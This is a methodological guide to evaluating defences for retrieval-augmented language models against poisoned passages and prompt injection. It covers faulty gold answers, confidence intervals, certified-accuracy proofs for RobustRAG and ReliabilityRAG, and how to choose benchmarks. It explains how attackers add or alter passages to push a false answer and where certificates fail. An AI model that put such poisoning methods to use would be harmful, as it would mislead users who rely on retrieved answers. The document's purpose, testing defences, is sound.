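| Uses wordings missing from the lists | 25 | 5 | 56.0% | 10.0 |
| Favours newer passages | 25 | 0 | 55.0% | 9.0 |
| Does both | 35 | 0 | 53.0% | 7.0 |
| Relies more on an old model's memory | 9 | 15 | 61.2% | 15.2 |

The defence that does both loses five points of its 12-point advantage. A rival with a true accuracy of 57% would score 55% if it answered the faulty questions as the undefended system does, and would wrongly rank above this defence. Relying on old memory, by contrast, makes a defence look better than it is.

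Both kinds of change are plausible in real defences. RobustRAG's keyword version writes its final answer from a list of keywords, so its wording may differ from that of a system that reads whole passages. ReliabilityRAG breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked passages, which will often be newer if the search engine favours recent pages.

The results of Wang, Cheng and colleagues show how well such errors cancel in practice. On TriviaQA, string matching gave all five systems scores between 7.4 and 8.1 points below the human ones, so the comparisons between systems were hardly affected. On Natural Questions, the shortfall ranged from 9.7 to 17.0 points. Even among the four systems scored by substring match it varied by 2.5 points, enough to change the order of two similar defences. (Another table in the paper gives different human scores for the same systems, but some of those are incompatible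 with its error rates.)

Faulty gold answers can also hide the damage from an attack. Suppose a system gives a correct answer that is missing from the gold list, then gives the attacker's answer after the attack. Accuracy on that question is zero both times, so the attack seems to have had no effect. The attack success rate counts the change, which is another reason to report both measures.

### Repairing the answer list

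A team can fix most of these problems by reading a few hundred responses. The first step is to score every system's responses, with and without the attack, by both substring match and an LLM judge. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes saving computing power by using the judge only on responses that fail an exact match. But a response that passes a substring match still needs the judge, because it may also contain the attacker's answer.

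Someone should then read every response the two scorers disagree on, without knowing which system wrote it. This will reveal many missing answers and judging mistakes, but not cases where both scorers apply the same outdated gold answer, so the team also needs to check a random sample of responses the scorers agree on. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark on long documents, shows the limits of a selective audit. Its corrections came only from questions that one system answered confidently and got wrong, so the error rate of the whole benchmark is still unknown.

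*Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes a good method for adding answers. The researchers pooled the gold answers with those from every system, looked for evidence for each answer, and classified the answer as a match, debatable or not a match. In a corruption test, the evidence must come from outside the attacked passages. An answer shouldn't be added just because several systems gave it, since the attacker's answer will often be among the most common responses. Debatable answers can stay off the main list if the team also reports how including them would change the scores.

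The team can add a date to questions whose answers change, as in "Who was India's environment minister in January 2018?" *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) similarly gives the model an "effective year" with each question. The passages must then cover that date, or the system will fail for lack of evidence. Dropping the questions is simpler but leaves a set that models can answer more easily from memory. In Pletenev and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 39.9% of the stable questions and 34.4% of the changeable ones without passages. A team that drops questions should therefore remeasure closed-book accuracy.

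The team should next check the judge against human verdicts, using the repaired list. A sample of 100 accepted and 100 rejected responses, as in *EnronQA*, is reasonable for a first check. It should include responses from every system, with and without the attack, and plenty that mention both answers. The team should report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected responses separately for each system, because a judge that is strict only with the defended system does more harm than one that is equally strict with all of them. If accepted responses are much more common than rejected ones in the full test, the team has to weight the overall error rate accordingly.

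The order of the gold answer and the response may also affect the judge's grade. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a scorer that grades each response twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averages the two grades. For yes-or-no verdicts, a person could read the responses where the two runs disagree.

Finally, the team should publish the edited list with the reason, evidence and date for each change, along with the judge's name, version and prompt. Reporting scores under both the original and edited lists would show how much the edits change the results and allow comparison with older papers. The edited list will still slightly favour the systems whose responses the team read, because it now includes their wordings. Anyone who later tests a new defence on the same questions should therefore review its unmatched responses in the same way, add any correct answers to the list and rescore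 the older systems.

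## Sample size, certified accuracy and how to read a results table

Shen and colleagues measured 68% accuracy for ReliabilityRAG and 53% for RobustRAG on RealtimeQA, using Mistral-7B with a prompt injection in the first of ten passages. Both scores come from the same 100 questions, and a different 100 could have given a much smaller or larger gap. Certified accuracy rests on a proof, but it is just as uncertain as an estimate for questions outside the sample.

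### Intervals for common sample sizes

*evalci* (2026), a paper about a Python library for comparing language models, treats an evaluation as an experiment whose score is a noisy estimate of performance on a larger population of questions. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

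A score of 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.046, so the interval is about 70% ± 9 points. The table gives the margin for other scores and sample sizes.

| Score | 50 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±13.9 | ±9.8 | ±4.4 |
| 60% | ±13.6 | ±9.6 | ±4.3 |
| 70% | ±12.7 | ±9.0 | ±4.0 |
| 90% | ±8.3 | ±5.9 | ±2.6 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. A margin of two points at 60% would take about 2,300.

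The formula fails close to 0% and 100%. For RobustRAG's attack success rate of zero on 50 biographies, it gives a margin of zero, but a system that repeated the planted date 5% of the time would produce 50 clean biographies about once in 13 tries. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 7% for the true rate.

Biography marks run from 0 to 100, so they need a different formula. Their margin depends on how much the marks vary between people, which neither evaluation reports. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the difference between two systems on 50 biographies would have a margin of about 8 points. The 5.6-point difference between RobustRAG and the undefended system under poisoning would then be smaller than the margin and could be due to chance.

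### Comparing two systems on the same questions

If ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG had answered separate samples, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(0.68 × 0.32/100 + 0.53 × 0.47/100) = 0.068, and the interval for the 15-point gap would be about 2 to 28 points. ReliabilityRAG would probably be better, but its advantage could be very small or very large. On Natural Questions, the same calculation for 54.8% against 44.4% on 500 questions gives an interval of 4 to 17 points, so there is stronger evidence for that 10.4-point gap than for the 15-point one.

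ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG answered the same questions, so a paired comparison is more suitable. It uses the difference between their scores on each question, which is 1 if only ReliabilityRAG is right, −1 if only RobustRAG is right and 0 otherwise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. Questions that are hard for both systems add nothing to the differences, so the interval is usually narrower than in an unpaired comparison.

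The published averages aren't enough for this calculation. All four rows of the next table are consistent with scores of 68% and 53%.

| Only ReliabilityRAG right | Only RobustRAG right | Both right or both wrong | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 85 | 8 to 22 |
| 20 | 5 | 75 | 6 to 24 |
| 32 | 17 | 51 | 2 to 28 |
| 47 | 32 | 21 | −2 to 32 |

The third row is roughly what one would expect if the two systems' successes were independent. The second is more plausible, since both systems read the same passages. If the systems were equally good, each of those 25 questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen only about 0.4% of the time.

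To run a paired test, a reader needs a file of each system's score on each question. *evalci* computes intervals and significance tests from such a file. Miller also recommends publishing the differences between systems, their standard errors and the correlation between the systems' scores. The correlation is a useful minimum because it lets a reader work out the paired interval from the averages.

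Repeated tests of one question don't count as extra questions. If an experimenter tests 100 questions with the corrupted passage in three positions, the three scores for each question are related. Treating all 300 scores as independent would shrink a 9-point margin of error to about 5, even if the position never changed the result. Clustered standard errors correct for this by accounting for correlation between scores from the same question, or from questions about the same news story. According to *evalci*, they can be more than three times as large as the uncorrected ones.

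A large table will also contain some large gaps by chance. If two systems are equally good, about one comparison in twenty will still appear significant at the 95% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to more than two models, so you can test whether any of them differ before comparing pairs.

The 15-point gap is less likely to be a chance result because related results point the same way. In the main results with ten passages, ReliabilityRAG beat RobustRAG in all 27 comparisons across three models, three benchmarks and three conditions. These aren't 27 independent tests, since they reuse the same questions and the same judge. If the judge were biased against answers built from keywords, every RobustRAG score would be lower. Outside those comparisons, ReliabilityRAG also didn't win on TriviaQA when a poisoned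 passage came first. RobustRAG was slightly ahead when both methods used Llama 3.2 3B, and the two were level when they used GPT-4o-mini.

### A proof for majority voting

The simplest certificate applies to multiple-choice questions. The system asks the model to choose an option from each passage separately, and the option with the most votes wins. If the system retrieves ten passages, one inserted passage replaces the tenth and leaves nine votes from uncorrupted passages.

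Let a be the number of honest votes for the leading option and b the number for the runner-up. The corrupted passage is never in the same prompt as an honest one, so it can't change any of the nine honest votes. It can only add one vote, which gives any other option at most b + 1. The leading option therefore wins whatever the corrupted passage contains if a is greater than b + 1. With k' corrupted passages, the lead among the remaining honest votes must be greater than k'.

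Suppose the question about the highest mountain has four options, and the nine honest votes are five for Everest, three for K2 and one for Lhotse. The attacker's best move is to add a vote for K2, which still loses five to four. The proof succeeds, and the question counts toward certified accuracy because Everest is the right answer, whereas a secure lead for a wrong option would score zero.

Now suppose the votes are five for Everest and four for K2. One more vote for K2 would produce a tie, so the proof fails and the question scores zero. An attack that promotes Lhotse would still fail, with five votes for Everest, four for K2 and one for Lhotse. Standard attacks use a false answer fixed in advance, which may not be the strongest rival. This is one reason robust accuracy is higher than certified accuracy.

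### RobustRAG's certified results

The table gives Xiang and colleagues' results for ten passages and one inserted passage. The biography rows show average marks out of 100, and the other rows show percentages of questions.

| Task and version of RobustRAG | Mistral-7B, no attack | Mistral-7B, certified | Llama 2 7B, no attack | Llama 2 7B, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, majority vote | 81 | 71 | 78 | 69 |
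| RealtimeQA, free answer, keywords | 71 | 38 | 64 | 34 |
| RealtimeQA, free answer, next-word | 62 | 37 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 61 | 26 | 56 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, next-word | 62 | 29 | 53 | 36 |
| Biographies, keywords | 64.8 | 46.6 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Biographies, next-word, lenient | 71.2 | 45.6 (estimate) | 70.6 | 38.8 (estimate) |
| Biographies, next-word, strict | 63.4 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

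Certified accuracy is 69–71% on multiple-choice RealtimeQA, 31–38% on its free-answer form and 26–36% on Natural Questions, and certified scores for biography generation range from 38.8 to 51.2. GPT-3.5, tested only with majority voting and keywords, scored 69.6%, 37.8%, 37.0% and 24.0 on these four tasks, in that order.

The form of the answer affects the results more than the source of the questions does. On the multiple-choice form, the proof covered 71 of the 81 questions that Mistral-7B answered correctly without an attack. On the free-answer form, with the keyword version, it covered 38 of the 71 that the model answered correctly without an attack. The results for the two free-answer sets differ by less, and which set scores higher depends on the model and the version.

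A free-form answer is harder to certify because the attacker isn't limited to a few options. In the mountain example with five Everest passages and one corrupted passage, "Everest" always passes RobustRAG's keyword threshold and a new word such as "Fuji" never does. But if one answer from a clean passage also mentions Nepal, the attacker can decide whether "Nepal" passes by repeating it or leaving it out.

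The proof has to hold with and without "Nepal", so the certifier runs the final call both ways and checks that the response is right each time. Ten such words give 1,024 combinations. With more than 15 words, Xiang and colleagues stop and score the question zero.

The keyword version also needs at least five informative passages among the nine honest ones, because with four the attacker's own keyword would survive. A majority vote can be secure with just two that agree, provided the others cast no vote. (The published pseudocode considers only words from the honest answers and so misses this case. Anyone who reimplements it should score a question zero unless the threshold is greater than the number of corrupted passages.)

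For short answers, the proof for the next-word version holds only if the leading word is ahead by more than 1 in total probability at every step.

Certified biography marks can't be compared with certified accuracy, because a biography can lose several details and still earn most of its marks. The proof behind these marks also covers only the judge's mark, and doesn't rule out a particular false claim. For Mistral-7B, even the best certified mark, 51.2, is below the 59.4 the model earned with no passages, where corruption could have had no effect. The result for Llama 2 is more impressive, since its certified marks of 38.8 to 46.4 are above the 19.6 it earned with no passages.

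Two of the biography values aren't proven bounds. In the lenient next-word version, the passages' preferred word appears only if its lead is more than 1; otherwise the model's own choice appears. One corrupted passage can shift the lead by up to 1, so when the lead among the honest passages is 2 or less, the attacker may be able to decide which of the two words appears. Each such step can double the number of possible biographies. The strict version requires a lead of 4, so only leads between 3 and 5 are in doubt, and far fewer biographies are possible.

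When a question had more than about a thousand possible biographies, Xiang and colleagues took the lowest mark from a random sample of 100. The lowest mark in a sample can't be below the lowest overall, so any sampling error makes the defence look better. With 2,000 possible biographies, the sample would have only a 5% chance of including the worst one. The values 45.6 and 38.8 are therefore estimates, and probably too high.

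A certificate also applies only to the exact system and passages tested. When Shen and colleagues ran RobustRAG with Mistral-7B on their own multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, its accuracy was 50% with an injection in last place, below the certified 71%. The two results are compatible because Shen and colleagues list the keyword version of RobustRAG instead of the majority vote, wrote new wrong options and collected their own passages.

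The proof for 38 of the 100 RealtimeQA questions does not apply to other questions. As an estimate for similar questions, 38% has a margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points.

### Adding a passage and altering one

Certified accuracy is lower if the attacker can alter a retrieved passage. The table gives Xiang and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B with one corrupted passage.

| Task and version | Passage added | Passage altered |
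|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 71 | 59 |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 38 | 28 |
| RealtimeQA, next-word | 37 | 23 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 26 | 20 |
| Natural Questions, next-word | 29 | 13 |

An attacker who alters a passage can replace the most useful one, whereas an added passage displaces only the lowest-ranked. In the case that passed, the honest votes were five for Everest, three for K2 and one for Lhotse. Suppose the tenth passage had voted for Kangchenjunga. If the attacker adds a passage supporting K2, it displaces the Kangchenjunga vote and Everest still wins by five votes to four. If the attacker instead changes an Everest passage to support K2, the two answers tie at four votes each. Each altered vote can reduce the lead by two, so a majority vote among all ten passages needs a lead of more than 2k'.

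The appendix with these results gives the keyword threshold as 30% of the informative answers, but the main text gives 20%. The results for an added passage are the same in both places, so one of the thresholds may be a misprint.

### Other results described as provable

Several other defences come with a theorem, but none of the theorems gives a percentage of questions the system is certain to answer correctly.

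ReliabilityRAG's main theorem covers the filter, not individual answers. It holds only when the number of passages is large enough, and it assumes that the contradiction detector's errors are independent and rare. With nine honest passages, the detector must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than 5.6% of honest pairs, and with 49 the limit falls to about 1%. The detector gets about 9% of a standard test wrong, although that test doesn't consist of short factual answers.

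Shen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the version that samples from fifty passages. In their worked example, the attacker's passages have 10% of the sampling weight, and the system returns a robust answer with at least 97.86% probability. In their experiment with nearly the same settings, a corrupted passage placed first entered the final set for 61.4% of RealtimeQA questions. The example assumes that the filter works whenever most samples are clean, but in the experiment the system dropped many honest passages because they were irrelevant, which gave the corrupted one more influence. The system still answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.8% for the undefended system.

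The bound that Tan and colleagues prove for PRA-RAG applies to the numerical representation of the text that the model receives, not to the answer. It requires more than half of the groups of passages to be free of corruption. With two corrupted passages out of ten, pairs meet this condition (28 of 45 are clean), but groups of three do not (56 of 120).

In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a separate model to measure how each passage changes that model's internal representation of the question, then remove the outliers. They prove that no poisoned passages remain if honest passages are in the majority, close enough to each other and far enough from the poisoned ones in this representation. They state that some false passages may not meet the last condition. A user also can't check that condition without already knowing which passages are poisoned.

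### One defence with two scores

RobustRAG's keyword version with Mistral-7B scored 61.0% on Natural Questions with no attack in its own evaluation, but 46.4% in the ReliabilityRAG evaluation. Treating the samples as independent, the interval for this 14.6-point gap is about 4 to 25 points, so chance in choosing the questions probably doesn't explain all of it. The two evaluations differed in at least three ways:

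| | RobustRAG evaluation | ReliabilityRAG evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | a separate sample of 500 |
| Passages | the team's own Google results | newer Google snippets, reranked |
| Scorer | substring match | GPT-4o as judge |

The published averages are not enough to attribute the gap to any one of these causes. The gap was about as large on RealtimeQA, where the two teams used the same hundred questions. This suggests that the passages, the scorer or some detail of the implementation matters more than the sample, but the similarity could be a coincidence.

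Separating the causes would take little work if both teams had saved their responses and passages. Grading the 100 original responses with GPT-4o would measure the effect of the scorer. Running the defence on the same questions with each team's passages, and grading both sets of responses the same way, would measure the effect of the passages.

Scores can differ even within one paper. Shen and colleagues tested the sampling version of ReliabilityRAG with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, with an injection in the first of fifty passages. They report 54% in their main results, 55.2% as an average of five runs, and roughly 48% in a figure that also summarises five runs. Random sampling explains some of the variation, but a seven-point difference between two five-run averages suggests that something else changed too.

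### A checklist for published tables

- How many questions are behind each score? For scores near 60%, a gap between two systems has a margin of about 14 points on 100 questions and 6 on 500 if there are no paired results.
- Did every system answer the same questions from the same passages, and can readers download the score for each question?
- Did the team run the rival defences itself, or copy their scores from other papers?
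- Does the table give each model's accuracy with no passages and with honest passages only?
- Does the attack do much damage to the undefended system?
- How many passages did the attacker control, out of how many, in which positions, and did the attacker add or alter them?
- Who or what graded the responses, and did anyone compare the grades with human ones for each system separately?
- Does an attack success rate appear beside the accuracy?
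- If the table reports a certified score, does the proof cover the answer itself, for each question and for any text the attacker could write? Look for footnotes that mark sampled values.
- How many comparisons did the team make, and did it choose the one in the abstract before seeing the results?

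## Choosing the benchmarks for a given defence

A team should write down what its defence claims to do before choosing question sets, because each claim can be tested on only some of them. For example, testing whether a defence keeps short answers correct when one web snippet in ten is false requires a different corpus and different measures from testing whether it keeps planted documents out of the search results.

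### From the claim to the question set

A filter that works on passages after retrieval can use any of the four benchmarks if the team saves the passages. The harder decision is how many honest passages should agree with each other. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG rely on such agreement, but other filters treat it as a warning sign. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that groups passages by similarity of meaning. Among groups of three or more passages, it deletes the group that scores highest on size, compactness and closeness to the question, on the assumption that texts written to support one false answer resemble each other more than honest texts do.

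Honest texts can resemble each other too. With no attack, the system's accuracy was 90% on ordinary passages but 72% when the passages included paraphrases of correct evidence. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect with TRACE, which looks for influential words that recur across passages. Its false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the answer. That is a very small sample, but the two results agree. Questions whose answers many pages repeat favour RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, while questions whose answers appear only once favour GuardRAG and TRACE. Comparisons of the two approaches should therefore report results for each kind of question separately.

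A defence inside the retriever needs to be tested on a fixed corpus rather than web snippets, because the search engine has already chosen the snippets and testers can't rebuild its index. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) describes two such defences. RAGPart splits every document into fragments, converts each fragment into a vector and searches with averages of several vectors, so words planted in one fragment carry less weight. RAGMask hides one stretch of a highly ranked document at a time and removes any stretch whose absence sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question.

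Errors in the Natural Questions gold answers hardly matter in this kind of test, because no language model answers the questions. Pathmanathan and colleagues count how often the retriever returns a planted document and how often it returns a relevant one. They call the first figure the attack success rate, but it isn't comparable with the share of questions on which a system gives the attacker's answer. They also concede that neither defence can catch a text such as "The capital of France is Berlin", which is close to the question in meaning. A team that wants to claim protection against false answers therefore has to run a language model on the retrieved documents.

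Testing a claim about long answers requires biographies or another task with many checkable facts in each response. Testing a claim about questions that combine several facts requires a multi-hop set such as HotpotQA, but choosing HotpotQA isn't enough by itself. One question in the GuardRAG paper asks what the football statistics body IFFHS voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Answering it requires knowing that his father is Peter Schmeichel and that the IFFHS voted Peter the world's best goalkeeper. But a passage about Peter is almost enough to answer the question because the two share a surname, and the poisoned passages state the whole false chain of facts on their own.

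ReliabilityRAG starts by answering from each passage separately, so it should do badly on questions that need two passages. But with GPT-4o and three poisoned passages among ten, Jiao and colleagues measured 84% on HotpotQA and 85% on Natural Questions, so few of their HotpotQA questions can have needed two passages. A stricter test would drop every question that the model can answer from a single passage, then corrupt only one of the facts needed for the answer, for example by changing the name of someone's father.

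To show that a system relies on retrieved evidence, a benchmark needs questions the model can't answer from memory. In another GuardRAG example, the question is which Pennsylvania county Macungie is in. The filter deleted five poisoned passages and all four clean ones that supported Lehigh County, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory, and the answer counted as correct.

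### The four benchmarks compared

The passage shares in this table come from Shen and colleagues' search for the exact gold answer.

| | Natural Questions (NQ-Open) | TriviaQA | RealtimeQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model need the passages? | often not | rarely, for large models | yes for older models, doubtful for newer ones | only for less famous people |
| Do several passages carry the answer? | 31% of passages | 19% of passages | 26% of passages | many for famous people, few for others |
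| Can a scorer check the answer? | short answer lists, many ambiguous questions | long lists of alternative names | easily with options, less so without | only with a judge and a check for the planted claim |
| Is there a plausible wrong answer? | yes, but it may be true | yes | yes, the quiz supplies several | yes for dates and places |
| Does the answer stay the same? | mostly | nearly always | only with the quiz date and saved articles | mostly, less so for living people |
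| Recommended use | comparison with earlier defences, and retriever tests on its fixed corpus | a second short-answer set with more reliable scoring | web-search defences on models that predate the news | claims about long answers |
| Leave it out if … | the claim is about answers and retrieval doesn't raise the model's accuracy | the model answers most of it unaided | the model already knows the news | nobody can check each text for the planted claim |

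### What recent papers chose

Recent papers seem to choose their question sets largely by habit.

| Defence | Question sets | Reason given | What the team scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA-RAG | Natural Questions, MS MARCO, HotpotQA | none | answers |
| GuardRAG | Natural Questions, MS MARCO, HotpotQA | none | answers, and which passages the filter removed |
| RAGuard | Natural Questions, NFCorpus (medical) | broad topics; sparse relevant documents | rank of the right passage, and attack success |
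| RAGPart and RAGMask | Natural Questions, FiQA (finance) | none in the main text | which documents the retriever returned |

PRA-RAG and GuardRAG use the same three sets as PoisonedRAG, and Chen and colleagues say they took theirs from it. The advantage of reusing these sets is that a team can test its defence on attack text it didn't write, because Zou and colleagues released PoisonedRAG's poisoned passages. Jiao and colleagues did this for one of their three attacks. However, those passages target Zou and colleagues' own hundred questions per set, so several papers' results on "Natural Questions" probably rest on the same hundred questions, with the same faults.

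All three sets have a fixed corpus, which suits an attack that has to get planted texts retrieved. The number of poisoned passages Jiao and colleagues used to compare GuardRAG with other defences is harder to justify. They tested with three and five in a pool of ten. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG need the honest passages that carry the answer to outnumber the poisoned ones, which will rarely happen with five. With one or two, GuardRAG has no group of three poisoned passages to delete. The comparison shows how the defences handle attackers who flood the results, but not how they handle one who gets a single page retrieved.

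The substring scoring in that evaluation also counts some responses as both correct and successful attacks. On Natural Questions with GPT-5 and one of the attacks, GuardRAG had an accuracy of 99% and an attack success rate of 13%, so at least 12% of the responses must have contained both the correct answer and the attacker's answer.

HotpotQA turned out to be a useful test of PRA-RAG, although Tan and colleagues don't explain why they included it. PRA-RAG picks a group of three passages and gives the model a weighted average of their numerical representations. With Mistral-7B and one poisoned passage among eight, it cut the attack success rate on HotpotQA to 3%, compared with 24% for RobustRAG. But it answered only 37% of the questions correctly, while RobustRAG answered 56%. Their accuracy on Natural Questions was much closer, at 62% and 66%. Averaging may blur details that HotpotQA questions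 depend on. It's unclear how much the attack contributed to PRA-RAG's low accuracy on HotpotQA, because the paper's tables give two figures for its accuracy without an attack, 38% and 49%.

Of these four teams, only Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) explain their choice of benchmarks, in *RAGuard*. Their defence, which shares its name with a different one from 2025, first trains the retriever to rank poisoned passages lower. A filter then reruns the model with each passage left out in turn, and removes the passage whose absence most changes the answer or most reduces the model's uncertainty. The team chose Natural Questions for its range of topics and NFCorpus because relevant documents are much sparser there.

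Both are sensible reasons for testing a retriever. But Kumar and colleagues report attack results for the filter only on Natural Questions, so the medical set adds no evidence that the filter works. The evidence from Natural Questions is thin. The attack never succeeded in tests of the filter, but without any defence it had succeeded on only 3–10% of the questions where it was possible, and each condition had between 33 and 190 such questions. At the 10% poisoning level, the published rates without a defence, 10.1% and 7.2%, would fit seven and five successes among 69 questions. If so, the filter stopped seven attacks in one case and five in the other, and the attack's true success rate against the filter could still be about 5%.

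The team also didn't report how many final answers were right, which matters for a filter that can delete the only passage containing the answer. RAGuard needs test questions from outside its training material because it trains its retriever on poisoned versions of benchmark passages. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the retriever may have partly memorised its training questions, and list a test on a new domain as future work.

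### RAGStress: exam questions with a corrupted knowledge base

*RAGStress*, dated October 2026, is about errors that build up in a knowledge base without any attacker, such as outdated facts, mistyped numbers and conflicting sources. It turns 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, into short reference articles. Each article states the question, the correct option with its letter, and the full list of options. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote twelve corrupted versions of each article, covering four types of error at three levels of severity. The clean and corrupted articles total 182,546.

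At test time, the system retrieves five documents, and document labels restrict the search to one type and severity. Each model answers the same 700 questions for each combination, enough to keep the margin of error below four points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over severity.

| Documents available | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
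|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Wrong answer in place of the right one | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Right answer plus a contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Mistyped number | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Off-topic sentences added | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| All versions mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

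The multiple-choice format needs no alias lists or judge, and every question comes with three wrong answers. The grid of corruption types and severity levels also shows differences between models that don't appear with clean documents, where all five scored at least 98.6%. With a substituted answer, Opus 4.6 scored 45 points higher than Qwen3-32B, although Qwen did better without documents. Severity mattered little for substituted answers. For contradictions, the moderate versions lowered scores the most for four of the five models, but a language model assigned the severity levels and no human readers checked them.

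The design also partly determines the result. A mistyped number or an off-topic sentence leaves the correct letter in the document, so a model can copy the letter and ignore the damage. The mixed condition is therefore milder than it sounds, since seven of the thirteen versions of each article (the clean one, three with mistyped numbers and three with off-topic text) still give only the correct letter.

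The other limitation matters more for anyone testing a defence. Each cell has only one document per exam question, and it is corrupted, so the other four retrieved documents must belong to other questions. A defence that compares passages has no accurate passage on the same question to compare with the corrupted one, and can do no better than discard everything. With substituted answers, all five models would have scored higher with no documents. These cells measure how readily a model follows a false document over its own knowledge, which isn't what RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG claims to improve.

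Models can also answer exam questions from memory. MMLU has been public for years, and four of the five models answered more than three-quarters of the questions unaided. It has no option for "the documents don't settle this", so a system gets no credit for noticing a conflict and declining to answer. The scorer takes the first A, B, C or D in a response. If it does this literally, a reply that begins "Based on the documents" counts as B. Such quirks might help explain why Opus 4.6 scored below the older Sonnet 4 without documents, and that score affects how surprising Opus 4.6's robustness looks.

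*RAGStress* is good for comparing types of error or deciding which ones a company should look for first in its own documents. To test a passage filter with it, a team would have to write several independent honest articles per question, leave the letters out of them and corrupt only some. The paper suggests varying the share of corrupted documents as a next step. It excludes other uses, including ranking models in general, judging retrievers and estimating how often real attacks succeed.

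### A worked selection for a web-search filter

Suppose a team has built a filter for a search assistant that runs on a 2026 model. The filter reads ten web snippets and removes any that conflict with the rest. The team wants to claim that one corrupted snippet in ten hardly affects short factual answers. To test this, it needs short questions, web snippets and facts the model doesn't know. It can leave out biographies, HotpotQA and a fixed corpus, but it should say that it hasn't tested long answers, questions that combine facts, or attacks on the search engine.

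| Set | Questions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New questions about news from after the model's training data ends | 500 | main result |
| NQ-Open questions with a single answer | about 160 | a second source of questions, with well-known faults |
| The RobustRAG team's RealtimeQA sample, run with Mistral-7B | 100 | checking the team's own copies of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG |

The team can generate the news questions automatically, as Li and colleagues did for OKBench. The team should keep only questions whose answers appear in at least three news outlets, and save the search results the same day. TriviaQA would mostly add questions like those in NQ-Open, so the team can leave it out.

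Filtering can leave few usable questions in NQ-Open. The *AmbigQA* annotations give about 880 test questions with one answer. Removing the tenth or so whose answers can change leaves roughly 790. If the model answers 60% of those unaided and the team removes them, 316 remain. If half of these have at least three snippets that support the gold answer, 158 are usable.

Removing the questions that the model answers correctly also raises the proportion with labelling errors. Suppose 3% of the 790 questions, or about 24, have a wrong gold answer. The model will seem to fail almost all of these, so they would make up about 8% of the remaining 316. Requiring three supporting snippets should remove many of them, because a wrong answer seldom has that much support, but someone should still read all 158 questions that are left.

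The main attack adds one corrupted snippet, which pushes out the tenth. The team tests it as a poisoned passage and as a prompt injection, in first, middle and last place, and repeats each position with a harmless snippet as a control. A run without any attack brings the total to ten conditions. Testing four systems (no defence, the new filter, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG) on about 660 questions produces about 26,000 responses. Smaller runs with two and three corrupted snippets would show where the filter starts to fail. A separate group that knows how the filter works should also try to get past it.

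An LLM judge labels each response as the right answer, the attacker's answer, a mixture of the two, or neither, with refusals counted separately. Each response is also checked with a substring match, and a person reads the responses where the two methods disagree and a random sample of the rest.

The team should decide which results would count against the filter before seeing the scores. The thresholds below are judgement calls, but they would be worthless if chosen afterwards.

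- In the worst position, the attack costs the filter more than five points of accuracy beyond what the harmless snippet costs. If few answers change, 500 questions can measure a loss of that size to within two or three points.
- With no attack, the filter scores more than three points below the undefended system.
- The filter gives the attacker's answer clearly more often under attack than in the run without one.
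- The filter deletes more honest snippets when many of them agree, as GuardRAG did.
- RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG does just as well on the same snippets.

If the attack lowers the undefended system's score by less than about ten points, the test is inconclusive, and the team needs a stronger attack to evaluate the filter.

### Keeping or replacing the old sets

Using the same dataset doesn't guarantee comparable scores, which weakens the usual argument for keeping Natural Questions and the other old sets. The two earlier scores for RobustRAG's keyword version with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, without an attack, were about 15 points apart, and Tan and colleagues report a third, 67%, that is higher than both. The old sets are still useful as a common starting point for rerunning earlier defences, and they have released attack passages.

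The better reason to use established benchmarks is that researchers have spent years finding and labelling their faults, while the faults in a newly generated set are still unknown.

However, Natural Questions has become too easy for newer models. GPT-5, defended by GuardRAG, scored 97% on it with five of Zou and colleagues' poisoned passages in the pool. A better defence could raise that score by at most three percentage points, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the gold answers in the full set are out of date, so a team can hardly tell an improvement in the defence from an error in the labels. Jiao and colleagues didn't report how many of the questions GPT-5 could answer without passages, so much of the 97% may come from memory.

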